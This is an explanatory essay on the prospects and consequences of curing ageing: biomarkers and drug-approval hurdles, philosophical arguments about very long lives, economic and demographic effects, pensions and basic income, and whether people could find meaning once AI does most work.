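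### Measuring ageing without waiting for deaths

A trial of a lung drug can measure patients' breathing after a year, but ageing has no equally direct measure. A one-year trial in 80-year-olds could count enough deaths instead, but the Gompertz formula, which estimates the risk of death at each age, predicts only about 41 deaths a year among 10,000 men aged 50. A drug that cut their risk by a quarter would prevent about ten of those deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

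Researchers therefore want a marker of biological age, a measure of how much a person's body has aged. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which measure chemical tags on DNA that change fairly regularly with age. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath combined the tags at 353 places in the genome into a formula that estimated people's ages with a typical error of less than four years. Some later clocks predict illness and death instead of age.

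An ageing clock can predict who will die sooner and still be a poor test of a drug, because a drug could change what the clock measures without extending life. Similarly, grey hair becomes more common as the risk of death rises, but dyeing it does not extend life.

Suppose an ageing clock averages ten bodily signs, and all ten read 70 in a man of 70. A drug returns three of them to the level of a 50-year-old, so the average falls to 64. If the man had become six years younger, his yearly risk of death would have fallen by about 40 per cent. But if those three signs are only by-products of ageing, like grey hair, his risk has not changed.

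Clocks that use blood samples can also mislead because different kinds of white blood cell carry different tags. A drug that changes the mix of cells can therefore lower the reading without making any cell younger.

Drug developers have made this kind of mistake before. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so the drug company Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise it. In a trial of about 15,000 people, the drug raised HDL by 72 per cent, but 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006.

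To trust a marker of ageing, researchers would need to see several different treatments improve it and then reduce deaths by about as much as it predicted. This is circular, because they need the marker to prove quickly that a treatment works. Old blood samples could partly solve the problem. Drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol have already prevented deaths in large trials, and researchers could use samples from those trials to check whether the marker also improved in people who took the drugs. But those drugs mainly protect the heart and blood vessels, so a marker that passed this test could still be wrong about a drug that rejuvenates cells.

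### Ageing as a target for approval

The FDA approves drugs to treat or prevent particular conditions, and it has never approved one for slowing ageing in people. Companies therefore tend to start with a single disease, as Life Biosciences did with glaucoma.

Another approach is to test whether one drug delays several diseases at once. The American physician Nir Barzilai and his colleagues designed a trial called TAME, which would give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. It would count heart disease, cancer, dementia and deaths together. The FDA was receptive to the idea in 2015, but ten years later the researchers still lacked the money to begin. Funding has been a bigger obstacle to this trial than the regulator, because metformin is cheap and out of patent, so no company stands to profit from the result.

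The FDA has been more open to treating ageing in dogs. In 2023 it accepted that a drug from the company Loyal could reasonably be expected to lengthen the lives of large dogs, one of the requirements for conditional approval. Large dogs often live less than ten years, so researchers can follow them until they die.

### Rules, weak drugs and slow experiments

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei blames part of the delay on regulators' assumption that most candidate drugs do not work and many cause harm. That assumption is sound for ordinary drugs, because about 92 per cent of those entering human trials fail. Amodei expects AI to produce safer drugs with larger effects, which researchers could test on fewer people. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked twice as well would need a quarter as many, or about 314 instead of 1,255. The smaller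 trial would be quicker to recruit and cheaper to run, but a 52-week treatment period would be no shorter.

Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some tests. AI might predict how the body absorbs a drug, which doses to try and whether the drug is toxic, so companies could avoid testing it on several species. He also suggests synthetic control arms, which use data on other patients to estimate what would have happened without the treatment, so fewer people need to receive a placebo. He wants more radical ways to speed up approval for treatments that work very well.

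His proposal most relevant to ageing is to develop surrogate endpoints, which are markers that a regulator accepts in place of outcomes such as death. But if a surrogate is wrong, a regulator may approve a drug that does not help. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid from the brain, although its trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. Its maker discontinued the drug in 2024.

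The covid vaccines are better evidence for Amodei. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine went from a published virus genome to emergency authorisation in about 11 months, including a trial with more than 40,000 people. The vaccine was very effective, governments had promised to buy it, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. But the trial needed only a few months to show a benefit because so many people were catching covid, whereas ageing does its damage over decades.

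McCarty's argument about slow experiments concerns research before animal testing and clinical trials. Slow experiments limit how many ideas researchers can test, and high costs limit the number further. The price of manufactured DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to 10 cents but has not fallen since 2020, and McCarty thinks another hundredfold drop would be one of the best ways to speed up research. Reading DNA has become much cheaper than writing it. Sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, yet biologists still cannot reliably tell which genes to edit to make a cell do what they want.

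The price of DNA and the speed of cell growth limit lab work, while phase 3 trials and approval take time of their own. Easing one constraint would not ease the other, and which matters more depends on the treatment. Rentosertib fits Amodei's account better, because its developer reported only 18 months of discovery before years of human trials. With ER-100, more than five years passed between the mouse results and the first patient. Most of that delay came before the FDA allowed the trial in January 2026, since Life Biosciences (2026) announced in June that it had treated the first patient. Some of the earlier animal work was done to satisfy the regulator, though it also gave the company evidence that the treatment would not cause cancer.

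In ageing research, a trusted marker would probably save more time than any other reform. If it cut each trial to two years, researchers could test five treatments in succession in a decade. A decade would be too short to test even one if they had to wait for deaths among people who began treatment at 50.

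## Whether a world without ageing would be good

Many people doubt that the world would be better if the trials succeeded and people could stay healthy until 150. *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, by Kuruc and Manley, cites a 2013 Pew survey that asked Americans about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120. Only 41 per cent agreed that these would be good for society, and 51 per cent disagreed. Answers depend heavily on the wording, though. In a 2022 poll that described research on ageing as a way to prevent cancer, dementia and heart disease, 69 per cent supported it and 8 per cent opposed it.

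### Williams's dilemma

The best-known argument that a very long life would be bad for the person living it comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that keeps her at 37 for 300 years. By the end she finds life empty, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought she was right, and that anyone who lived long enough would end up in her position.

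Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set out his reasoning step by step. It begins with what Williams called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or see her children grow up. The desire for water is different, because people want water only if they are going to live anyway. Williams argued that, given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she has. One of two things then happens:

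- Her character stays the same. She has nothing left to live for, and life becomes unbearably tedious.
- Her character changes and she acquires new desires. She escapes boredom, but her life is now so unlike anything she once cared about that her earlier self had no reason to hope for it.

An example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan illustrates the second possibility. A 20-year-old with a fatal illness can take a cure that would give her about sixty more happy years but replace her tastes, friends and plans with ones she now dislikes. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse, but they are only guessing, and plenty of people who expected to die at 25 would presumably take the cure.

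### Would people run out of things to live for?

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, denies that boredom is inevitable. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, such as climbing Everest, which most people want to do only once or a few times, from repeatable ones, such as listening to music. Repeatable pleasures stay enjoyable if people leave enough time between them. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer compares spacing out these pleasures to rotating crops, and imagines studying physics, then working on a novel or the piano before going back to physics.

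Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, thinks even this would eventually lose its appeal. He argues that a person who had seen enough great paintings could still find new ones, but none that engaged her in a new way. Kagan may be right about paintings, but his argument is weaker when applied to friendships. Fischer and his co-author Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin find it absurd to suppose that a person could have so many close friendships that another would add nothing to her life.

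Forgetting would also help prevent boredom. Christopher Belshaw points out that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring partly because the viewer remembers the other nineteen. Roy Perrett finds the idea of endlessly forgetting and repeating things nauseating, and thinks such a life would be meaningless even if it never felt boring.

Other philosophers accept that people's characters would change but deny that this is a reason to die. Sophie-Grace Chappell argues that a person's projects overlap like the threads in a rope, so she never has to replace them all at once. But gradual change is not always more welcome than sudden change. Marya Schechtman argues that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly, and Pereira and Timmerman give the example of someone who gradually turns into a political extremist.

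David Benatar's objection to Williams is more damaging. A small child has almost none of the desires she will have at 40, and might be appalled to learn that she will become a philosopher instead of a footballer. Williams's argument implies that she has no reason to grow up, which is hard to believe. If she has a reason to live to 40 despite changing so much, a 40-year-old may also have a reason to live to 150.

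Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, arguing that some people might enjoy living forever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing immortality is also a gamble, because a person who would have enjoyed it loses an unlimited amount of good life.

### A long life that people can end

Most of this argument is about living forever, which no medicine could provide. Elina was 337 when she gave up, more than twice the lifespan Amodei forecasts. Even if ageing stopped completely, people could still die in accidents. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, therefore distinguish between kinds of immortality. Aaron Smuts worries that people with endless time would put everything off, and they use the distinction to reply that someone who might still die has a reason to start now.

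Being able to stop treatment also makes Gorman's bet much less risky. A person who took regular treatments against ageing could stop and grow old in the usual way, much as Elina did by refusing the elixir. A permanent gene therapy would not allow this, so the risk depends partly on what kind of treatment researchers develop.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined choosing every week between another healthy week and a painless death, and said he would choose the week. Fischer would also choose the week every time, and says this amounts to choosing to live forever. The two choices aren't quite the same, because a weekly choice lets him change his mind, but the weekly one is much closer to what medicine could offer.

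MacLean raises a different doubt in *Longevity*. He argues that one more beach holiday would not add value to the life of someone who has already lived a normal one. That is plausible for a holiday, but much less so for seventy more healthy years, in which a person could raise a second family or learn a new profession.

Kuruc and Manley suggest a way to check whether people prefer the current human lifespan only because they are used to it. If human beings had evolved to stay healthy for twenty years longer, nobody would propose making them age earlier to give their lives more meaning. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that 80 years is about right, but it cannot show that 150 would be better than 100.

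### How much an extra year is worth

*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion. Sinclair has a commercial interest in the result, since he co-founded the company behind the eye treatment.

The method starts from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one death on average. Scott and colleagues use that figure as the value of an average American life between the ages of 25 and 65. They then work out how much each future year contributes to that value, given a person's likely health, spending and leisure, giving less weight to more distant years.

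The value of extra time depends heavily on health:

| First improvement for a 60-year-old | What it is worth to them |
|---|---|
| One more year of life, with health declining as now | $257,700 to $285,600 |
| Slower ageing that adds one year of life | $378,500 |
| One more year of good health, with no change in lifespan | $536,900 to $570,800 |

The total value of slower ageing comes to $29.7 trillion for people alive in 2017 and $7.9 trillion for people not yet born. Ten extra years of life would be worth $367 trillion. At 2 per cent interest, that is equivalent to about $7.2 trillion a year, a third of American GDP in 2019.

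These totals are hard to reconcile with the values for individuals. The lowest value the paper lists for the first extra year from slower ageing is $178,700, for a newborn. If each of the 325 million Americans alive in 2017 valued that year at only $178,700, the total would be $58 trillion, about twice the $29.7 trillion reported. A treatment that adds a year to a newborn's life may add less to an older person's, which could explain part of the gap.

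Goldman and colleagues valued a gain of 2.2 years for Americans over 51 at $7.1 trillion, while Scott and colleagues valued a similar case at $21 trillion. These estimates are all very large, but the exact amounts are not reliable.

The estimate measures how much people want healthy years, including years of leisure, and none of it is money that a government could tax to pay for a basic income. AI could raise or lower that amount. People with plenty of money would give up more of it for another year of life, while people who had lost their wages and had nothing to replace them could offer very little. The estimate also leaves out how one person's long life affects everyone else.

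### How many people there would be

If the number of births stays the same every year, population eventually settles at a simple product:

population = births per year × life expectancy

With 100 million births a year and a life expectancy of 80, the world would have 8 billion people. At a life expectancy of 160, the same number of births would give 16 billion. Births would have to fall to 50 million a year to keep the population at 8 billion.

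Births are already falling in most of the world, and in the very long run population size depends more on how many children people have than on how long they live. If women have about 1.5 children each, every generation is three quarters the size of the one before. Even if nobody ever died, a first generation of 100 people would be followed by 75, then 56, then 42, and the total would never exceed 400. With two children each, every generation would add another 100 people, and the population would grow without limit. These sums could change if women who stayed young for longer also had more children.

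A cure for ageing would also increase the population slowly. About 132 million babies are born each year, so if all deaths stopped tomorrow, the world's population would grow by 1.6 per cent a year, less than it did in the 1960s.

The demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected how defeating ageing would change the population of Sweden, which was 9 million in 2005. According to *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, it would grow by no more than 22 per cent in a hundred years under a radical scenario. More, in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, reports that it would have shrunk by a third without any life extension. Defeating ageing would therefore leave Sweden with about 11 million people instead of 6 million, nearly twice as many.

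In countries with few births, longer lives could be a welcome way to slow population decline. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* finds that lengthening lives would slow the decline more than raising fertility would in at least 28 countries and territories. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the United Nations expects it to have 5.5 million in 2050. It would have 6.3 million that year if Bulgarians lived as long as the Japanese, compared with 5.9 million if women immediately began having enough children to replace their generation. Countries where women have four or five children face the opposite problem, and the Swedish figures don't show what would happen there.

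Kuruc and Manley argue that a larger population would make people richer, because more people produce more ideas and share the cost of things like roads. They estimate that each 1 per cent rise in the working-age population raises income per person by about 0.5 per cent. That benefit would probably shrink if AI produced most of the ideas, but the extra people would still compete for land in the best places.

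### Leaders and fortunes that last

Death regularly removes people from powerful positions. American Supreme Court justices can serve for life, so if all nine stay for 30 years, a seat becomes free about every three years. If they stay for 100 years, a seat becomes free about every eleven. A country could solve this with fixed terms, but the people holding the posts might be the ones who have to approve the change.

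A cure for ageing may also slow science. The physicist Max Planck thought that new theories win mainly because their opponents die. Azoulay and colleagues found some support for this. After eminent life scientists died, researchers who had not worked with them published more in the dead scientists' fields.

Kuruc and Manley reply that older scientists resist new ideas partly because their brains have aged, which the treatment would delay. They add that a larger and richer society could employ more researchers, and that twenty extra healthy years would more than double the time scientists spend at their peak. The first reply is not convincing. The scientists in that study died early, often while still very productive, so their influence probably kept outsiders away more than any mental decline did. Universities could limit such influence by capping how long anyone runs a department or controls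 grants.

Dictators are a more serious worry. Kuruc and Manley cite research showing that when a dictator dies naturally in office, the regime usually survives and democracy hardly ever follows. But a regime can become much less cruel without becoming democratic. The Soviet Union released more than a million prisoners in the months after Stalin died in 1953, and China began its market reforms within a few years of Mao's death. Spain did become a democracy after Franco died in 1975. People under a dictator who did not age would have to remove him, and a loyal drone army could make that nearly impossible.

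Private fortunes could last longer too. An investment of $1 million that returns 3 per cent a year above inflation grows to $2.4 million in 30 years and $7.9 million in 70. Today many fortunes shrink when heirs divide them, spend them or pay tax on them. If owners lived twice as long, governments would collect inheritance tax half as often, while automation was moving more income to owners. A yearly wealth tax does not depend on deaths, although it can discourage saving.

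### Who would get the treatment

Rich people would almost certainly get the first treatments. The richest 1 per cent of American men already live about 15 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent, and a treatment that only the rich could afford would widen that gap and give its users more time to build wealth.

The usual reply is that nearly every medical advance reaches the rich first, and that this was no reason to do without sanitation. Kuruc and Manley add that improvements in health have spread to poor countries faster than gains in income. They also expect insurers and public health systems to subsidise a treatment that prevents so many expensive diseases. Britain's National Health Service would have a strong reason to do this. A private American insurer would have less reason, because most of its customers move to the public Medicare programme at 65, before they develop most of those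 diseases.

A cure for ageing could spread widely and still arrive too late for many people, as HIV drugs did. In 2000 a year's supply of those drugs cost more than $10,000. Generic versions cut the price to about $350 the next year and later to less than $100, but millions of Africans died before they could get them. A pill as cheap to make as metformin could spread quickly. Some gene therapies now cost more than $2 million per patient, so a treatment of that kind could take decades to reach everyone unless AI made it much cheaper to produce.

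*The ethics case for longevity science* (Han and de Magalhães, 2026) defends research on ageing partly on grounds of autonomy and self-ownership. If people have a right to stay alive, the risks of entrenched power and unequal access are reasons to limit terms of office, tax fortunes and subsidise treatment, but not to withhold treatment.

### Pensions when people live to 150

A person who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85 has 20 years of retirement for 45 years of work. If she still retired at 65 but lived to 150, she would have 85 years of retirement. A stable population of people like her would have almost two pensioners for every worker. To keep the original ratio of work to retirement, she would have to work until 110.

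Olshansky and colleagues call the benefits of slower ageing a "longevity dividend", partly because healthy people can work and save for longer. But Goldman and colleagues warn that governments will save money only if they raise the age at which people qualify for state benefits. One way to do this is to pay pensions only to people with few expected years left. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* uses a threshold of 15 years, so old age starts later as people live longer. Governments would find this hard to introduce. In 2023, a plan to raise the French pension age from 62 to 64 brought more than a million protesters onto the streets.

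A retirement more than four times as long would require only about twice the savings. At a return of 3 per cent above inflation, an income of $40,000 a year from age 65 to 85 requires about $595,000. The same income until 150 requires $1.23 million, and $1.33 million would provide it forever. But returns might fall if everyone tried to save that much.

A sudden cure would cause trouble for anyone who had already promised pensions for life. If doctors gave a 70-year-old the physical condition of a 50-year-old, he would draw his pension for about 17 more years, which would raise its cost by about 70 per cent.

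### Would people need a basic income more?

All of these solutions assume that people can find work. In *Building a Post-work Utopia* (2017), the philosopher John Danaher argues that the longevity dividend disappears if machines have taken most jobs. People would then depend on others for their whole lives, not only in old age, which he calls a "whole-life dependency problem". He concludes that longer lives strengthen the case for a basic income.

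The figures in Kuruc and Manley's paper show that the economic gain from longer lives depends on people working. They consider a treatment that adds twenty healthy years and lengthens careers from 40 to 60 years. Output rises by 50 per cent and population by 25 per cent, so income per person rises by 20 per cent (they say 25, but 1.5/1.25 is 1.2). If machines did all the work, longer lives would not raise output. The same output would have to support 25 per cent more people, so income per person would fall by 20 per cent.

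A basic income would therefore become more expensive as well as more necessary. If the population doubled while output stayed the same, a payment of $12,000 each would cost about 25 per cent of GDP instead of 12.4 per cent. But the population would take most of a century to double. An economy growing by only 2 per cent a year would quadruple in 70 years, and the payment would then cost about 6 per cent of GDP, even for twice as many people. Longer lives would make a basic income unaffordable only if AI failed to produce much growth.

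Long lives would also make it more important that the payments last. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a government abolishes them. Someone who relies on the payments for 20 years has an 82 per cent chance of receiving them throughout, but someone who loses her job at 45 and lives to 150 has only a 35 per cent chance. Owning shares would give people more security, but someone who sold hers at 30 might be without them for 120 years. Governments would therefore have a better reason to stop people from selling all their shares.

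## Purpose when work is no longer needed

The fifth premise of the utopian case is that people with income, health and free time would live well. A woman who lost her job to a machine at 45 and lived to 150 would have 105 years of free time, and even if her payments never stopped, she would want something worth doing. Some of the people building AI are unsure that the premise is true. According to Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (2026), Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both think finding meaning will be harder than any technical or economic challenge.

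A job can give a person something to do, a chance to achieve something, and people who need her. These are easy to confuse because they usually come together. A nurse has tasks to fill her shift, she achieves something when she helps a difficult patient walk again, and her patients need her. If an AI nurse did everything better, the human nurse could still fill her time with gardening or learning Greek. She could still achieve things, though perhaps not in medicine. But her patients would no longer need her, and it isn't obvious that any hobby could replace being needed.

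### The severance problem

Danaher wants paid work to end. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that modern jobs put people at the mercy of their bosses, take over their time and thoughts, and are becoming less secure. He does not idealise work, so his doubts about a world without it are worth taking seriously. Marinescu picks out two of these doubts, the severance problem and the agency problem, from Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* (2019).

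Danaher (2017), in *Building a Postwork Utopia*, gives the reasoning behind the severance problem. It comes to four steps:

1. A life gains meaning when a person uses her mind to pursue the good, the true or the beautiful, for example by relieving suffering or making a discovery.
2. This requires a link between what she does and what happens in the world. Usually she has to help cause the result, understand it, or both.
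3. Machines that can replace most paid work will also do much of the helping and discovering.
4. Automation will therefore cut the link in many of the activities that now give people's lives meaning.

The first two steps come from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. Enthusiasts for a world without work tend to miss the third, because they imagine machines taking only the dull jobs. Danaher sees no reason for automation to stop there. His example was science, where algorithms were already finding patterns in ways that scientists could not follow. Since he wrote, AI that picks drug targets and designs proteins has made the example much stronger.

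Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, list four things that affect how great an achievement is: the value of the result, how far the person caused it, how much effort or stress it took, and whether the person chose to do it. Suppose an AI can quickly find a drug that would once have taken a chemist three years. A chemist today then achieves less than her predecessors did, whether or not she uses the AI. If she uses it, the drug is just as valuable, but she did little to cause it and spent only an afternoon on it. If she refuses its help and works for three years, the effort is all hers, but her result adds nothing because the AI found the drug on the first day.

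Scripter (2024) replies in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that automation can create achievements as well as destroy them, and he thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not shown that it destroys more than it creates. For example, a director who could never afford a film crew might make a film with AI. But this reply works only while people still direct the machines. If AI also chose better stories than the director and made better films from them, the director would be in the same position as the chemist.

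### The agency problem

Danaher's other worry is that people would become passive. A moral agent can take responsibility for what she does. A moral patient is someone whose well-being matters but who leaves it to others to look after. Adults are both, though a healthy adult acts more like an agent and a baby more like a patient. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, argues as follows:

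1. Anything that suppresses moral agency threatens some of the basic values of our civilisation.
2. Robots and AI are likely to suppress moral agency.
3. They are therefore likely to threaten those values.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that liberal states leave people alone largely because they consider them capable of running their own lives. For the second, he considers where people now exercise agency, starting with work. He calls a basic income "agency-denying" in some ways because people receive it without producing anything. They might turn to politics and public service instead, but an official who approves an algorithm's decision to refuse someone welfare without understanding the reasons is only rubber-stamping it. That leaves private life, where apps already choose people's dates and tell them when to exercise.

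In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan accepts that AI assistants would be tempting but says Danaher has not shown that most people would give in. He cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Many readers say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to live their own lives.

Chan is right that Danaher has no data on this. But entering Nozick's experience machine is a single dramatic decision, which makes it easy to refuse, whereas people hand decisions to an AI assistant one at a time, each for a good reason. Many drivers, for example, can no longer find their way without satellite navigation, though hardly any of them decided to lose the skill.

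Marinescu offers a more hopeful example, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and is kind to strangers. She argues that his attitude, rather than the particular job, gives his life meaning. He could still be kind to strangers if robots cleaned the toilets, but he would probably find it harder to take pride in cleaning, because nobody would need him to do it.

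### Losing work and losing the point of effort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about the dangers of superintelligent AI, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would live for if everything went right. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

In his review *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two problems. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn. In deep redundancy, even that effort is pointless, because tiny robots condition people's muscles while they sleep and AI edits knowledge into their brains.

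Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. His solution is a "leisure culture", in which schools and society prepare people to enjoy art, nature, sport, conversation and spiritual life rather than for jobs. For deep redundancy he suggests "artificial purpose", meaning challenges that AI designs to stretch people. He also questions Metz's theory, asking why a person who loves and appreciates what is good must also produce some of it for her life to have meaning.

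Someone who loves music but cannot play a note does not seem to lead an empty life, so it is fair to ask whether appreciation can be enough to make a life meaningful. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never really answers this question. Bostrom shows that a theory of meaning could allow for a life of appreciation, but does not defend that theory against its rivals or say how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

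A basic income and a cure for ageing would bring only shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy requires technology far beyond anything else in the utopian case, so the case does not depend on solving Bostrom's harder problem. However, parts of that problem could arrive early.

### A climb, a game and a child

When a machine can do a task, people can still achieve something by doing it themselves if that is part of the goal, but not if the goal is to help somebody. A French pilot landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest in 2005, yet hundreds of people still climb the mountain every year because they want to get to the top on foot, which no machine can do for them. But if a climber were carrying medicine to a village cut off by snow, and a drone could deliver it in ten minutes, insisting on walking would only make sick people wait.

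Chess is the usual example of an activity people kept doing after computers beat them at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by the end of 2022 the website Chess.com had more than 100 million members. Players ban computer help in their games against each other.

Lee Sedol, a South Korean who won 18 world titles at the board game Go, reacted very differently. He lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. Danaher and Nyholm report his explanation that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. In 2024 he said that losing to AI "meant my entire world was collapsing", according to Of Bugs and Men's *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?*

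Most chess players want to beat people of about their own strength, and computers do not prevent that. Lee wanted to play Go better than anyone, which a machine could make impossible. His reaction is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary hobbyists would feel, though it may be a good one for leading scientists. Human Go players have made better and more original moves since AlphaGo, partly because they study the machines' play.

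Parenting is a harder case because the child's welfare is at stake. In a passage that The Independent quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI so good at raising children that parents would slightly harm their child whenever they did it themselves, which he calls "DIY parenting". Arena Magazine makes the general point that many activities people think they value for their own sake lose their appeal once the person doing them is no longer helping.

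Parents today are rarely the best people for any one part of raising a child. A trained teacher would usually explain fractions better, yet nobody thinks a father harms his daughter by helping with her homework. Courts do not move children from adequate parents to better ones. Children also want particular people, and an AI cannot be a child's own father, however patient it is. This preference protects parents less from being replaced if an AI raises a baby from birth, because the baby may become attached to the AI.

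The size of the difference matters too. Most parents could reasonably ignore an AI that would make their children slightly happier, but not so easily one that would prevent most fatal accidents. Danaher similarly argues that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving put others at risk for their own satisfaction.

| Activity, once a machine does it better | Something to do | Achievement | Being needed |
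|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing for pleasure | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only by fellow climbers |
| Chess | Unchanged | Smaller for those who wanted to be the best | By opponents and teammates |
| Finding new drugs | Possible as a hobby | Much smaller | Gone |
| Raising a child | Unchanged | Smaller if the child would do better without it | Depends on whom the child is attached to |

### What unemployment shows

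The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around the start of 1930. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues went there in the winter of 1931–32, when most families had nobody in work. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as in 1929, even though borrowing had become free. Men stopped wearing watches, walked slowly, and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run, which gave their days structure.

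Jahoda later listed what a job provides besides pay: a timetable, regular contact with people outside the family, shared goals, status and identity, and a reason to be active. A choir or a football club can provide all of these, but few people now belong to one that takes up forty hours a week. A choir also doesn't make its members attend when they feel low, which may be when they most need to.

Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. Marinescu cites a 2009 study by Sullivan and von Wachter, who followed men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs. Their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the first year and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. For a man who lost his job at 40, that would mean dying 1 to 1.5 years earlier. The men who lost the most income also had the largest rise in deaths, so poverty or worry about money probably explains part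 of the effect.

Unemployment is a poor guide to a society in which nobody has to work. The people of Marienthal lived on relief worth a small fraction of their old wages, and they could lose even that by accepting money for odd jobs. Unemployed people are supposed to be looking for work, so every week without a job is another failure. Most people around them still have jobs, and Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment in Britain hurt people less when more of those around them were unemployed too.

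Retirement is a better comparison, since pensioners have an income and nobody expects them to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their days hardly changed. The improvement probably came from no longer counting as unemployed. Stevenson cites American research by Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in which low-income workers reported a greater sense of purpose after they retired. The gain was largest among people leaving jobs they disliked.

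This evidence only partly supports the optimists. Unlike people who had never worked, pensioners can feel that they have earned their rest. Many also have children who need help with childcare because they work.

The first generation to lose its jobs could have a much harder time than later ones. Some writers say that people can find meaning elsewhere, often in better things than a job. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that other sources exist but replies that people build up meaning over years, through particular skills, colleagues and plans, and that a new hobby cannot replace thirty years as a translator. The first generation would also lose its jobs while society still judged people by their work.

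Scripter limits his argument to this transition. The economist Daniel Susskind, whose work he discusses, suspects that people find meaning in their jobs mainly because they spend so much of their lives at them. If that is right, children who grew up without expecting to work would find meaning elsewhere. Nobody can test this yet, and even if it is true, it would not help the translator, who grew up expecting to work.

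### Does more money bring more meaning?

People in richer countries report higher life satisfaction than people in poorer ones. Stevenson finds that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling income from $10,000 to $20,000 a year is associated with about the same gain as doubling it from $50,000 to $100,000. If AI made everyone much richer, average life satisfaction would probably rise.

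In a Gallup survey of 132 countries, Oishi and Diener found that people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had "an important purpose or meaning". The link disappeared once Oishi and Diener accounted for how religious each country was, so wealth itself may not reduce meaning. Stevenson also finds little connection between a country's income and how often its people feel bored, feel proud of something they did, or do something interesting.

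Japan's government has collected more direct evidence than a comparison of countries, which cannot show what would happen to a particular person who became richer. In 2024 it began asking people to rate from 0 to 10 how much *ikigai* (whatever makes life worth living) they feel. People with higher incomes reported somewhat more *ikigai*, but income was much more strongly linked to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community were much more closely linked to *ikigai* than income was.

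This could mean that volunteering gives people a purpose, or that people with a purpose are more likely to volunteer. If volunteering does give people a purpose, free time could help a great deal, provided that people spent it helping others who still wanted their help. If robots took over delivering meals to lonely pensioners, for example, the pensioners might still want the volunteers' company.

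### When machines took over the housework

Stevenson uses twentieth-century housework as a precedent. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed a great deal of hard labour, but at first they did not give women much more free time. Families began to expect cleaner houses, whiter shirts and more elaborate meals. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs did more than 50 hours of housework a week in the 1960s, including childcare and shopping, about as much as in the 1920s. By Stevenson's narrower measure, mothers did 32 hours a week in 1965, more than mothers and fathers combined do now.

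As housework became less necessary, many women felt that it had lost its purpose. In 1963 Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name". She wanted women to build their lives around education, public life, creative work and paid jobs, rather than return to chores such as beating rugs. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century.

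Stevenson expects AI to have a similar effect in offices, where people will first have to produce more, faster and to a higher standard, and only later find that their skills no longer matter. She thinks society should start honouring other roles now, such as carer, mentor, neighbour and volunteer, so that people have something to move into.

But the housework story may be hard to repeat, because much of the new purpose came from paid work, which AI would remove. Men whose physical jobs disappeared had no equally good alternative, and Stevenson describes how many also withdrew as partners, fathers and neighbours. Losing their jobs seems to have made it harder for them to keep these other roles.

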